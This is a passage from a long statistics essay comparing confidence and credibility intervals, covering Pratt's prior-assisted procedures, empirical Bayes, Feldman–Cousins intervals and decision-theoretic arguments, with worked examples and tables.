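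What can be said about an interval also depends on what the reader can see. Jaynes's interval based on the average failure time always has the same width, so someone who sees only its limits can do no better than forecast a 90% chance that it contains θ. Someone who also sees the three failure times can tell that it doesn't. A reader who has other information about θ may be able to improve on any forecast that Lee would allow, as the doctor did with the prevalence of flu.

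### How researchers read their intervals

Most users of confidence intervals don't draw these distinctions. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey, Rouder and Wagenmakers reported a survey of 120 researchers and 442 first-year students, all in psychology. The respondents read that a professor had found a 95% confidence interval for a mean from 0.1 to 0.4, then marked six statements as true or false. Three of the statements were that there is a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, that we can be 95% confident that it does, and that it would fall in that range in 95% of repeated experiments. The last of these confuses the interval with the procedure, because repeated experiments would give different limits.

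All six statements were false under the survey's scoring. The researchers endorsed 3.45 of them on average, and the first-year students, who had not yet been taught statistical inference, endorsed 3.51. Only about 3% of the researchers rejected all six. Researchers who said they had more experience with statistics did no better. Morey and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that the misunderstanding is pervasive.

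These numbers are hard to interpret. Random guessers would endorse three of the six statements on average and reject all six 1.6% of the time, which is not far from the results. So the results may mean that many psychologists don't know what a confidence interval is, and not that they share one particular wrong belief. The correct answer to every statement was also "false", so people who tend to agree with statements would do worse.

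In a 2016 reply, Miller and Ulrich argued that respondents could reasonably have read the probability in some of the statements as referring to repeated sampling, which would make those statements true. Morey and his co-authors rejected this in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. The statement about being "95% confident" is a particularly doubtful test, since textbooks teach students to use those words. In Lee's view, even a 95% probability of coverage can be a legitimate forecast, as long as nothing in the data suggests a different figure.

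García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana repeated the survey in 2016 with two correct statements added. First-year students endorsed the correct and incorrect statements equally often, as they would if they were guessing. Master's students also said which questions they would have left blank if allowed. With those answers removed, these students were clearly more likely to endorse the correct statements than the incorrect ones.

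## Can a prior be used without giving up the guarantee?

Bayesia's prior gave her small sets but reduced her coverage of jar B to 20%. In 1961 the statistician John Pratt proposed using a prior only to choose among procedures that have the stated coverage at every θ. The analyst picks the one with the smallest average size under the prior. Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, call such a procedure "frequentist, assisted by Bayes".

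Neyman found that no confidence procedure for a normal mean is best for every true value. Averaging each procedure's performance over a prior gives it a single score, so a best one exists.

### Average size as a sum

Because the size of a set is the number of jars in it, the average size is the sum of the fractions of deliveries on which each jar is included. With the brother's original sets, jar A is included on 95 of the 400 imagined deliveries, B on 347, C on 203 and D on 110. These add up to 755, so the average size is 755/400, or 1.89, as we found earlier.

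The same holds for the length of an interval:

average length = ∫ P(θ′ ∈ C(X)) dθ′

Here X follows its overall distribution m(x), and the integral runs over every candidate value θ′. The length of C(x) is the integral over θ′ of a function that is 1 when C(x) includes θ′ and 0 otherwise. Averaging this length over x and swapping the order of integration gives the identity. Cortinovis and Caron (2024), in *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions*, call it the Ghosh–Pratt identity, since J. K. Ghosh also published it in 1961.

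The procedure includes θ′ exactly when the observation falls in the acceptance region A(θ′). Each parameter value therefore adds its own term to the average length, and we can choose each acceptance region separately.

For a given θ, accepting an observation x adds f(x|θ) to the coverage and m(x) to the average length. We want 1−α of coverage for the least length, so we start with the observations that give the most coverage per unit of length:

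1. Rank the observations by f(x|θ)/m(x), from largest to smallest.
2. Accept them in that order until their total probability under θ reaches 1−α.

Doing this for every θ gives the acceptance regions. In Neyman's construction, the confidence set then consists of every θ whose region contains the observed data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the most powerful tests, this choice of regions is optimal when the total can equal 1−α exactly. With counts, accepting the last observation can push the total above 1−α, and another combination of observations is occasionally better.

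### The jars with equal priors

By Bayes' rule, f(x|θ)/m(x) equals p(θ|x)/p(θ), the factor by which the observation multiplies the probability of θ. With equal priors, ranking by this factor gives the same order as ranking by posterior probability. The table repeats Bayesia's posterior probabilities, with the cells Pratt's rule selects in bold.

| Chips | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Jar D | Set | Credibility |
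|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | **22.6%** | **24.5%** | 50.9% | {B, C} | 47% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 17.3% | 18.2% | **63.6%** | {D} | 64% |
| 2 | **73.7%** | **25.3%** | 0% | 1.1% | {A, B} | 99% |
| 3 | 57.1% | **40.8%** | 0% | 2.0% | {B} | 41% |
| 4 | 0% | **26.9%** | **72.0%** | 1.1% | {B, C} | 99% |
| Coverage | 70% | 81% | 80% | 70% | | |

In jar A's column, two chips has the highest figure, and two-chip cookies make up 70% of the jar, so we stop there. For jar B, we accept three, four and two chips, which cover 69% of its cookies, and then zero chips, which brings the total to 81%. Jar C needs four-chip and zero-chip cookies (67 + 13 = 80%), and jar D needs only one-chip cookies.

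Under equal priors, the new sets contain an average of (53×2 + 110×1 + 95×2 + 49×1 + 93×2)/400 = 1.60 jars, compared with 1.89 for the original confidence sets and 1.53 for Bayesia's credibility sets. Trying the other combinations shows that no 70% confidence procedure has a smaller average under these priors. The new sets are also no larger on average than the original ones for any type of jar. The average size stays at 1.71 for A and falls from 1.75 to 1.61 for B, from 1.94 to 1.80 for C and from 2.15 to 1.29 for D. The brother can therefore switch to the new sets without believing anything about the deliveryman.

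None of the new sets is empty, so an opponent can no longer be sure to win by betting against him after every chipless cookie. But the credibility of the set for a cookie with three chips is still 41%. The set for a chipless cookie leaves out jar D, which is the most probable jar and has the highest share of chipless cookies. Evans and Zheng objected to the same fault in the original sets.

Pratt's rule can also produce empty sets. In Müller and Norets's example with two parameter values and three observations, the rule with equal priors gives the procedure they described, which reports the empty set after the third observation.

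### A cut-off for each column or for each row

Bayesia and Pratt both include a jar when its posterior probability is high enough, but they set the cut-off differently. Bayesia sets one for each chip count, so that the row's total credibility reaches 70%. Pratt's rule sets one for each jar, so that the column's total coverage reaches 70%. Under Pratt's rule, the minimum posterior probability is 73.7% for jar A, 22.6% for B, 24.5% for C and 63.6% for D. With three chips, the rule therefore excludes A, which has a posterior probability of 57.1%, but includes B, which has 40.8%.

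Cortinovis and Caron also describe a rule that applies a single cut-off to the whole table. It gives the smallest average size if only the average coverage has to reach the stated level. For the jars, a cut-off of 40% selects {D}, {D}, {A}, {A, B} and {C} for zero, one, two, three and four chips.

| Where the cut-off is set | Average size | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Lowest credibility |
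|---|---|---|---|---|
| For each jar (Pratt) | 1.60 | 75% | 70% | 41% |
| For each chip count (Bayesia) | 1.53 | 79% | 20% | 72% |
| One for the whole table | 1.12 | 71% | 20% | 51% |

The single cut-off produces much smaller sets, but it guarantees neither the coverage for a particular jar nor the credibility after a particular cookie.

### A normal mean

Suppose again that a laboratory measures θ once with a standard error of 1, and that the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overall distribution of x is then normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Apart from terms that don't involve x,

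log [f(x|θ)/m(x)] = −(x−θ)²/2 + x²/4 = −(x−2θ)²/4.

The ratio is largest at x = 2θ and falls off equally on both sides, so the acceptance region is 2θ ± h. We choose h for each θ so that the region has a probability of 95%:

Φ(θ + h) − Φ(θ − h) = 0.95.

This gives h = 1.96 at θ = 0, 2.65 at θ = 1 and 3.64 at θ = 2. The region for θ = 2 therefore runs from 0.36 to 7.64, while the usual region runs from 0.04 to 3.96. When θ = 2, both procedures miss it 5% of the time. The usual procedure's misses are split equally between unusually low and unusually high measurements, while almost all of Pratt's come after low ones. The prior makes low measurements the most common, and their intervals can be shorter because they can exclude 2.

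At x = 0, the interval contains every θ with 2|θ| ≤ h, which gives ±1.645. This is 16% shorter than ±1.96. The table compares the intervals for other measurements.

| Measurement | Usual interval | Credibility interval | Pratt's interval | Width of Pratt's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 | −1.39 to 1.39 | −1.64 to 1.64 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.04 to 3.96 | −0.39 to 2.39 | 0.02 to 3.64 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 0.61 to 3.39 | 0.78 to 5.64 | 4.9 |
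| 10 | 8.04 to 11.96 | 3.61 to 6.39 | 2.79 to 11.64 | 8.9 |

Pratt's interval is shorter than the usual one when the measurement is within about 2.5 of zero. If the prior is right, this happens 93% of the time, and the average width of Pratt's interval is 3.44, compared with 3.92 for the usual interval and 2.77 for the credibility interval. The laboratory would need about 30% more measurements to shorten the usual interval to 3.44.

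The credibility of Pratt's interval still varies with the measurement, so it doesn't generally equal the confidence level. Under the same prior, the credibility is 98% after a measurement of 0, 92% after 2 and 96% after 4. The usual interval's credibility is only 48% after a measurement of 4, so Pratt's interval matches the posterior better when the data and the prior disagree.

The gain at the 95% level can't be much larger than this. Yu and Hoff show that the interval extends more than 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measurement, however the procedure divides the 5% between low and high measurements, so it is never more than 16% shorter than the usual one. The gain can be larger at lower confidence levels. With a prior standard deviation of half a standard error, the 50% interval is about a quarter of the usual width when the measurement equals the prior mean.

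### What a wrong prior costs

The prior determines only how to divide the 5% between low and high measurements for each θ. Any division gives 95% coverage, so a wrong prior can make the intervals longer but can't reduce their coverage. The table repeats the earlier test, in which the analyst assumes the true parameters have a standard deviation of 1 and is sometimes wrong.

| Standard deviation of the true parameters | Average coverage of her credibility intervals (width 2.77) | Average width of Pratt's intervals (coverage 95%) |
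|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 3.37 |
| 1 (as she assumed) | 95.0% | 3.44 |
| 2 | 78.5% | 3.73 |
| 3 | 61.9% | 4.13 |
| 5 | 41.3% | 5.07 |

Pratt's intervals are shorter on average than the usual length of 3.92 until the true standard deviation reaches about 2.5, so an analyst can be considerably wrong about the standard deviation and still get shorter intervals.

However, the loss for a single measurement has no limit. Far from zero, the interval runs from about (x − 1.645)/3 to x + 1.645, so its width grows by two thirds of a unit for every unit that x moves away from zero. A measurement of 20 gives an interval 15.5 wide, four times the usual width. From an interval this wide, the analyst can at least tell that the prior and the data disagree. The width of the credibility interval doesn't reveal this, because it is 2.77 whatever the measurement is.

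Pratt's 1961 example shows how little the coverage depends on the prior. Its 95% interval, as given by Bahamyirou and Marchand, runs from the smaller of 0 and x − 1.645 to the larger of 0 and x + 1.645. The rule produces this interval when the analyst is certain that θ is 0. Its coverage is 100% at 0 and exactly 95% everywhere else. A credibility interval under the same prior would be the single value 0 after every measurement, so it would never cover any other θ.

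The 1961 interval is also useful when θ is known to lie between −1 and 1. Cutting off the parts outside that range never leaves it empty, because it always includes 0. The cut interval covers the whole range only when x is within 0.645 of zero. If θ is 0, this happens 48% of the time, whereas the usual interval, cut in the same way, covers the whole range 66% of the time. Bahamyirou and Marchand report that Evans, Hansen and Stark proved in 2005 that the cut 1961 interval has the smallest possible maximum expected length when the range extends at most 3.29 standard errors either side of zero.

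As with any choice of procedure, the analyst has to fix the prior before she sees the measurement.

### Many groups

Researchers who study many similar groups can get a prior from the data and still keep the coverage guarantee. For each group, Yu and Hoff estimate the distribution of the group means from all the other groups and use it as the prior for that group's interval. Because the group's own data play no part in choosing the prior, the coverage is exactly the stated level for every group, as long as the measurements within the group follow a normal distribution. The group means don't have to be normally distributed. Yu and Hoff also extended Pratt's method to Student's t intervals, because the standard deviation is rarely known.

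They applied the method to measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes in Minnesota. For each of the 82 counties with at least two homes in the data, they calculated a 95% interval for the mean on a logarithmic scale. The new interval was shorter than the standard t interval in 77 counties, and the standard intervals were 30% wider on average.

This is more than the 16% limit for a known standard deviation, but the limit is higher when the standard deviation is estimated from a small sample, and many of the samples were small. With three homes, the standard interval extends 4.30 estimated standard errors on each side. Putting the whole 5% in one tail reduces that to 2.92, so the limit is a 32% reduction. With two homes, it is 50%.

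Yu and Hoff then simulated 10,000 data sets, treating each county's sample mean and variance as the true values. The average widths were 2.28 for the standard intervals, 1.60 for the new ones and 1.61 for *empirical Bayes* intervals, which are credibility intervals with a prior estimated from the groups. The coverage of the empirical Bayes intervals was about 95% on average, but it ranged from about 91% to 98% across counties. In this simulation, the new intervals had exact coverage in every county and were no wider on average than the empirical Bayes intervals.

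Hoff (2022) points out in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* that the coverage of an empirical Bayes interval can be arbitrarily close to zero for a group whose mean is far from the others. Such groups may matter most, as counties with high radon levels do. Pratt's method keeps its coverage for these groups, but it is also least precise for them. The five counties where the standard interval was shorter than Pratt's had moderate to large samples and averages some way from the overall average. A health department that cared only about the counties with the highest radon levels would gain little from Pratt's method.

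Empirical Bayes intervals are still suitable for questions about the groups as a whole. Hoff's example is an insurer that charges one premium to everyone who made the same number of claims, and so needs an average over those people.

*Exact adaptive confidence intervals for linear regression coefficients* (2017) extends the method to regression, where the intervals are again narrower near the prior mean and wider elsewhere.

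### Priors that limit the loss

Cortinovis and Caron prove that the unlimited growth in width comes from the thin tails of the normal prior. If the prior's tails fall off more slowly, the width is bounded. If they follow a power law, the interval also returns to the usual x ± 1.96 for extreme measurements. Their suggested default is the *horseshoe* prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. They also show that, for a normal measurement, Pratt's interval always contains the posterior mean, so an analyst can report the two together.

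One study compared three priors, all centred on zero, on data from 4,113 people tested for breast cancer. It used a regression with 2,541 coefficients and 70% intervals.

| Prior | Coefficients with a shorter interval than usual | Width for the intercept, compared with usual |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 93% | about 48 times |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | about 93% | about 1.5 times |
| Horseshoe (power-law tails) | about 90% | about the same |

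The intercept, the constant term in the regression, was far from zero. The horseshoe prior avoided a useless interval for it, but the gain on the other coefficients was slightly smaller. The coverage in this example is only approximate, because the analysis used a normal model for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### Combining the method with machine learning

Several recent methods get the prior information from a machine-learning model and use Pratt's approach to protect against its mistakes. Cortinovis and Caron (2025), in *FAB-PPI*, start from *prediction-powered inference*, which averages many model predictions and then corrects for their average error, estimated from a smaller number of real measurements. They put a horseshoe prior on that average error because they expect it to be usually small but occasionally large. The intervals are shorter than the standard ones when the predictions are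 good and return to the standard ones when the predictions are poor. The coverage is a large-sample approximation, whichever prior is used.

In *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) study physical models too complicated for anyone to write down f(x|θ). They train a neural network on labelled examples to approximate the posterior, and the mix of parameter values in those examples acts as the prior. They then use a separate set of examples to estimate the cut-off each parameter value needs for 90% coverage. For a fixed θ, ranking observations by the posterior probability of θ is the same as ranking them by f(x|θ)/m(x), so this is Pratt's rule with estimated cut-offs.

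In one test, the network estimated properties of stars from their spectra after training on an unrepresentative sample of stars. Its 90% highest-posterior sets had almost no chance of containing the true values over large parts of the parameter range. With the new cut-offs, coverage was close to 90% across the whole range. The resulting sets provably have the smallest average size among valid confidence sets when the training examples match the objects under study.

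However, the guarantee requires a large set of calibration examples from the same physical process as the real data. Training on the wrong mix of parameter values does not harm coverage, but using the wrong sampling model for the calibration examples does.

The same trade-off appears in *conformal prediction*, which gives intervals for a future observation instead of a parameter. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes Hoff's 2023 result that ranking possible outcomes by their probability under a Bayesian model gives the shortest intervals on average if the model and prior are right. If either is wrong, the intervals keep their coverage but can become much wider.

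## Which guarantee suits which purpose?

In the normal example, a credibility interval is shorter on average than any confidence interval, including a prior-assisted one, if the prior is right. But only the confidence interval keeps its stated coverage when the prior is wrong. How much each of these properties matters depends on what the interval is for.

### Many teams, one quantity

Suppose 100 laboratories each measure the same quantity θ once, with a standard error of 1, and all use the normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the true value of θ is 3, about 41 of their 95% credibility intervals will contain it, and adding another thousand laboratories wouldn't change that share.

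Averaging the laboratories' results largely cancels their measurement errors, which differ, but not the pull towards zero, which is the same in every laboratory. The average of the 100 interval centres will therefore be close to 1.5. With the usual confidence intervals, about 95 of the 100 contain 3, and the centres average about 3. The robots that all sampled a type-B jar were in the same position as these laboratories.

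Bayesians reply that anyone who can pool the data should do so instead of counting intervals or averaging their centres. With all 100 measurements and the same prior, the posterior is centred near 2.97, and coverage at θ = 3 rises back to 94.1%. More data also improves coverage under many other priors. *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism* (Berger, 2023) describes a result of John Hartigan's for equal-tailed credibility intervals. For essentially any prior that doesn't rule out part of the parameter's range, the gap between their coverage and the stated level shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size.

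This is a good reply if the laboratories publish their measurements. If they publish only posteriors, a reader might combine them by multiplying them, which counts the prior 100 times. The resulting interval would be about 1.36 to 1.64, which is very precise but completely wrong. To avoid this, the reader has to know each laboratory's prior and remove it.

You can't work out the prior from the posterior alone. *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, a set of notes adapted from papers by the statistician Philip Stark, repeats an example by Lucien Le Cam. The posterior for θ, a coin's chance of heads, is proportional to θ¹⁰⁰(1−θ)¹⁰⁰. It could come from a flat prior and 200 tosses, or from a strong prior and no tosses.

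The argument also depends on the laboratories sharing a prior. If their priors were centred on different values, scattered around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, then 95% of their intervals would contain 3. But scientists in one field read the same papers and are likely to make similar guesses. Stark's notes mention anchoring in entire disciplines, with Millikan's work and the speed of light as examples.

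Feldman and Cousins (1997), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, prefer confidence intervals for publishing experimental results, because these depend only on the sampling model. They think scientists who have to make decisions probably do reason as Bayesians, and should, using their own beliefs and the results of earlier experiments as the prior. Publishing confidence intervals seems right for a quantity that many teams will measure, although publishing the measurements themselves would be even better.

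### Many quantities, one method

The situation changes if each use of the method concerns a different quantity. Berger imagines a computer program that calculates intervals for many users with unrelated problems. Its average stated confidence is 90%, but only 70% of its intervals contain the true value. He calls this program very misleading, whether or not its intervals are Bayesian.

He formulates the requirement as the *empirical frequentist principle*. Over repeated practical use, the average accuracy achieved should be no lower than the average accuracy reported, and ideally the two should be equal. Let sᵢ be the confidence that the program states for the i-th problem. For intervals, the ideal version is that the difference

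(s₁ + … + s_N)/N − (number of intervals that contain their true value)/N

goes to zero as the number of problems N grows. Many people accept a negative difference, which means the intervals are right more often than stated. The level sᵢ may depend on the data, and nothing in the formula requires θ to be random.

Neyman's guarantee applies across a series of different problems, so a confidence procedure with exactly the stated coverage satisfies the principle if the problems are independent. If the coverage varies with θ, stating the lowest coverage satisfies the conservative version.

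Credibility intervals provide average coverage when the true values follow the prior, and they do so with fewer measurements than confidence intervals. A manufacturer that tests thousands of similar parts and knows how they vary would waste money by using confidence intervals.

If the manufacturer doesn't know how much the true values vary from part to part, it can often estimate this. If the measurements have a variance of 2 across many parts and the measurement error has a variance of 1, the true values have a variance of about 1. This is the empirical Bayes approach, which Berger notes is frequentist in his sense by definition. The estimate needs many parts. With only 20, the variance of the measurements has a standard error of about 0.65, so the estimated variance of the true values could easily be 0.4 or 1.6. As before, the main danger is an estimate that is too low.

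Berger sees the same danger in priors based on expert opinion. Experts tend to give priors that are too concentrated unless the analyst takes considerable care. Such priors could explain how a program's 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time.

A customer whose part is unusual may object that average coverage doesn't protect her. In the normal example, when a part's true value is more than 2 from the average, the credibility interval contains it only 65% of the time. The manufacturer can reply that nobody knows beforehand which parts these are, and that among parts with the same measurement, 95% of the credibility intervals contain the true value. The usual confidence interval does so for only 48% of the parts that measure 4. I would side with the manufacturer if it knows the population well, but the customer's objection is reasonable if the prior is a guess.

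Berger does not think matching averages is enough. If the data show how reliable an interval is, as the distance between the submarine's bubbles does, he wants the stated level to vary with that reliability. A constant level and a varying one can both satisfy the principle, but the varying one gives each user more information.

The principle also shows how intervals differ from hypothesis tests. Suppose half of the hypotheses that a team tests are true, and each test rejects a true hypothesis 5% of the time and a false one 50% of the time. Then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50) = 9.1% of the rejections are wrong. The error rate among rejections depends on how many of the hypotheses are true, so a 5% test doesn't guarantee that only 5% of rejections are mistakes. A 95% confidence procedure does guarantee that at most about 5% of all its intervals are wrong, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a selection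 of them, such as those that exclude zero.

### One decision

Suppose the gardener with two sprouts out of four must decide today whether to sow a field from the same packet. Sowing costs £100, and the crop will be worth £180 times the sprouting rate. With the merchant's records as the prior, the expected rate is 0.070 × 0.2 + 0.511 × 0.5 + 0.419 × 0.8 = 0.60, so the crop is worth £109 on average and he should sow. With equal prior weights, the expected rate is 0.5, so the crop is worth £90 on average and he shouldn't sow.

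The confidence set after two sprouts, {0.5}, is little help to the merchant. It leaves out the rate of 0.8, which has a 42% probability given his records and would earn him £44. A confidence level is a property of the procedure, so he can't use it to weigh the £44 against possible losses.

An analyst can also decide without a prior. Stark's notes describe decisions as a game against Nature. In the Bayesian version, Nature draws θ from a prior that the analyst knows. In the frequentist version, the analyst doesn't know how Nature chooses θ, and a cautious analyst picks the rule with the smallest worst-case average loss, called the *minimax* rule. In the gardener's case, this rule is more cautious than most gardeners would be. It is never to sow, even if all four seeds sprout, because any rule that sometimes sows loses money on average when the rate is 0.2.

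Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem* connects the two versions. A *loss function* measures how bad each action is for each value of θ. The *risk* of a rule at θ is its average loss over the data that θ could produce. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it.

In the cookie jar example, suppose the loss is 1 for each jar in the reported set, plus 1.5 if the set leaves out the true jar.

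| Rule | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Jar D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brother's original sets | 2.16 | 1.93 | 2.14 | 2.60 |
| Pratt's 70% confidence sets | 2.16 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| Bayesia's 70% credibility sets | 1.33 | 2.71 | 1.33 | 2.03 |

Under this loss, Pratt's sets dominate the brother's original sets, so there is no reason to use the originals. Pratt's sets and Bayesia's do not dominate each other.

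Wald showed that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule minimises the average risk under some prior, or is a limit of rules that do. The reason is easiest to see with two parameter values:

1. Plot each rule as a point, with its risk at θ₁ on one axis and its risk at θ₂ on the other.
2. Choosing between two rules at random gives any point on the line between them, so the points form a region without dents.
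3. The admissible rules lie on the lower left edge of this region.
4. Through any point on that edge we can draw a straight line that touches the region without entering it. Its equation has the form w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ = constant, where R₁ and R₂ are the two risks and the weights are not negative.
5. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are a prior, and the rule at that point has the smallest average risk under it.

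When a parameter can take infinitely many values, some admissible estimates are only limits of Bayes estimates. For example, the measurement x is an admissible estimate of a normal mean under squared error loss. No proper prior produces it, but it is the limit of the estimates from wider and wider normal priors.

Cyan's second post, *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, suggests that this theorem might persuade a frequentist to prefer posterior distributions to confidence intervals. Cyan combines it with the earlier result that posterior intervals don't in general have the stated coverage, and concludes, with the caveat "to me, anyway", that a rational agent can't be perfectly calibrated in full generality.

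The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns a given loss function and the actions that go with it. The theorem applies to an interval only if reporting that interval is the action. The gardener could use his posterior to decide about the field and still publish a confidence interval for other growers.

Even when the action is to report a set, an admissible rule can be a confidence procedure. Suppose again that each reported jar adds a loss of 1, but leaving out the true jar now adds 1.6 if it is A or D and 5 if it is B or C. With equal priors, including A or D lowers the expected loss only if its posterior probability is above 62.5%, and including B or C only if it is above 20%. This gives exactly Pratt's sets, which cover every jar at least 70% of the time. I don't know why anyone would choose this loss function, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

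The best set to report depends on the loss function. With equal penalties of 1.5 and equal priors, the rule with the smallest average loss is to report {A} after two chips, {C} after four and the empty set after any other count. A rational agent may therefore report the empty set, though Bayesia thought doing so was crazy.

The theorem also gives no basis for choosing a prior. Estimating a normal mean θ as 7, whatever the data, is admissible under squared-error loss because no other rule does as well when θ is 7. Admissibility is therefore a weak reason to trust a particular posterior.

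What survives of Cyan's conclusion is the shortfall in coverage that follows from the averaging identity, and that result doesn't need Wald's theorem.

Calibration over many statements, as opposed to coverage at every parameter value, helps rational decisions. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that the best way to use fully calibrated forecasts is to act as if they were correct, whatever the user's goals. They add that full calibration is practical only for forecasts of very few quantities at once.

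People can also be poorly calibrated without being irrational. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that someone unsure of their own calibration can still make rational decisions, though the theory may be much harder to apply. According to *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, we should expect rational people to deviate from calibration in some tests, so we need to predict those deviations before we call anyone overconfident.

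### A quantity with a physical limit

A measurement of a mass or a particle production rate can be negative even though the true value can't. Suppose θ is at least 0 and the measurement x is normally distributed around θ with a standard error of 1. If we cut off the negative part of the interval x ± 1.96, nothing is left when x is below −1.96. This happens 2.5% of the time when θ is 0.

Feldman and Cousins consider a physicist who uses the usual 90% interval, x ± 1.645, measures −1.8 and gets an empty interval. She knows that her experiment is one of the 10% that give a wrong interval. If she publishes the empty set, the procedure will keep its coverage, but they call this "not very comforting".

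Feldman and Cousins also found a problem that, as far as they knew, nobody had recognised, and they called it flip-flopping. Many physicists choose between publishing an upper limit and a two-sided interval after seeing the data. The imaginary "Physicist X" reports an upper limit if x is below 3 and a two-sided interval otherwise, and treats negative measurements as zero. If θ is 2, his intervals contain it only when x is between 2 − 1.28 and 2 + 1.64, which has a probability of 85%, so his "90%" intervals are not confidence intervals.

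Their solution is a new way to choose the acceptance regions in Neyman's construction:

1. For each possible measurement x, find the allowed value of θ that fits it best. This is x itself if x is positive, and 0 if it isn't.
2. For a given θ, calculate the ratio R = f(x|θ) / f(x|best-fitting value).
3. Add measurements to the acceptance region of θ in decreasing order of R until their total probability is 90%.

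R is the probability of the data under θ divided by their probability under the allowed value of θ that fits them best. Suppose a particle detector records 3 background events on average. If the signal adds 0.5 on average, the probability of seeing no events is 3.0%. With no signal, which is the best fit to a count of zero, the probability is 5.0%. The ratio is therefore 0.61, and the acceptance region for 0.5 includes a count of zero even though 3.0% is low by itself.

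The interval can't be empty, because the best-fitting value always has R = 1, the highest possible ratio, so its acceptance region always includes the measurement. The interval also changes automatically from an upper limit to a two-sided interval at x = 1.28, so the physicist doesn't have to choose between them after seeing the data.

The alternative is a credibility interval from a prior that is flat from zero upwards. The table compares 90% intervals, using the highest-posterior interval for the flat prior.

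| x | x ± 1.645, cut at zero | Feldman–Cousins | Credibility of the Feldman–Cousins interval, flat prior | Flat-prior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | empty | 0 to 0.40 | 64% | 0 to 0.84 |
| −1 | 0 to 0.64 | 0 to 0.81 | 78% | 0 to 1.15 |
| 0 | 0 to 1.64 | 0 to 1.64 | 90% | 0 to 1.64 |
| 1 | 0 to 2.64 | 0 to 2.64 | 94% | 0 to 2.38 |
| 2 | 0.36 to 3.64 | 0.58 to 3.64 | 89% | 0.45 to 3.55 |

The Feldman–Cousins intervals cover every θ exactly 90% of the time. The coverage of the flat-prior intervals, computed numerically, is 91% at θ = 0, 94% at 1 and 88% at 2. It falls to a minimum of 86% near 2.7, then rises back towards 90%. Neither result is bad, and a physicist could reasonably use either method for θ well away from zero.

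The dispute is about the top rows. Even if θ were 0, a measurement would be −2 or lower only 2.3% of the time. The Feldman–Cousins interval at −2 is very short, so the experiment looks unusually precise. Counting experiments have the same problem. With no events, the flat-prior upper limit is 2.3 whatever the expected background. The Feldman–Cousins limit falls as the expected background rises, so a badly designed experiment with a large background could report a tighter limit than one with little background, even if neither detected any events.

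A Bayesian finds this absurd, because if the detector recorded no events, there were no background events, and the number the physicists expected no longer matters. Feldman and Cousins answer that the objection comes from reading a confidence interval as a probability statement about θ. They accept that readers need more information, though, and suggest that an experiment that sees fewer events than its expected background also publish its *sensitivity*. This is the average upper limit that experiments with the same expected background would report if there were no signal. For example, an experiment that expects 3.5 background events and sees 2 would report an upper limit of 2.7 and a sensitivity of 4.6.

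I think the sensitivity is an improvement, but needing it means the interval can't be interpreted on its own. Zech is more critical and wants an interval to measure the precision of an experiment, so that equally precise experiments give equally wide intervals. He even prefers an interval of impossible values, such as a mass between −2 and −1 electronvolts, to an empty one, because it is more informative. He recommends intervals based only on the probability of the observed data under each parameter value. He also reports that most particle physicists favour classical methods in principle but use more or less Bayesian ones in practice, and that they had at least eight methods for computing the upper limit on a count.

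Philosophers have debated a similar case, in which a single observation X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and θ. The best two-sided 95% interval for θ runs from X to 20X, or from 10 to 200 if X is 10. Teddy Seidenfeld claimed that Neyman's theory still recommends 10 to 200 if we learn that θ is at most 15. Mayo (1981), in *In Defense of Neyman-Pearson Theory*, replied that it is open to question whether a two-sided interval is appropriate once θ has an upper bound.

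Her reply is reasonable, since a one-sided interval works better here. X is below 0.95θ with 95% probability, so the statement "θ is at least X/0.95" has 95% coverage. When X = 10, this gives an interval from 10.5 to 15. Cutting the interval from 10 to 200 at 15 leaves 10 to 15, which we already knew contained θ. But the one-sided interval is empty if X is above 14.25, so the choice of procedure still needs some care.

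### Jaynes's challenge

Jaynes's 1976 paper, which contains the failure-time example, compares Bayesian and confidence intervals on six common problems. In every case, he found the Bayesian method easier to apply and its results the same or better. He thought confidence intervals were satisfactory only when they agreed closely with Bayesian ones, and said that no one had yet produced a counterexample.

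On Cross Validated, Laurent gave the example of a clinical trial in which the parameter measures the risk of death. Its true value is 10, but the prior is concentrated around 1. If the prior is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the trial gives a measurement of 10 with a standard error of 1, the 95% credibility interval is 4.1 to 6.9. Credibility intervals computed this way would almost never contain the true value, while the confidence interval x ± 1.96, where x is the measurement, would contain it 95% of the time.

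The question had ruled out examples that depend on an incorrect prior. This removes the main advantage of confidence intervals, which need only a correct sampling model, while credibility intervals also need a correct prior. The exclusion is understandable, because a wrong sampling model would invalidate a confidence interval just as thoroughly. In this case a careful Bayesian would notice something wrong, because a measurement of 10 is more than six standard deviations from what she expected under her prior.

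Conventional priors give better counterexamples because they don't express anyone's mistaken opinion. With 100 quantities and a flat prior for each, the credibility interval for the sum of their squares had almost no chance of containing the true value.

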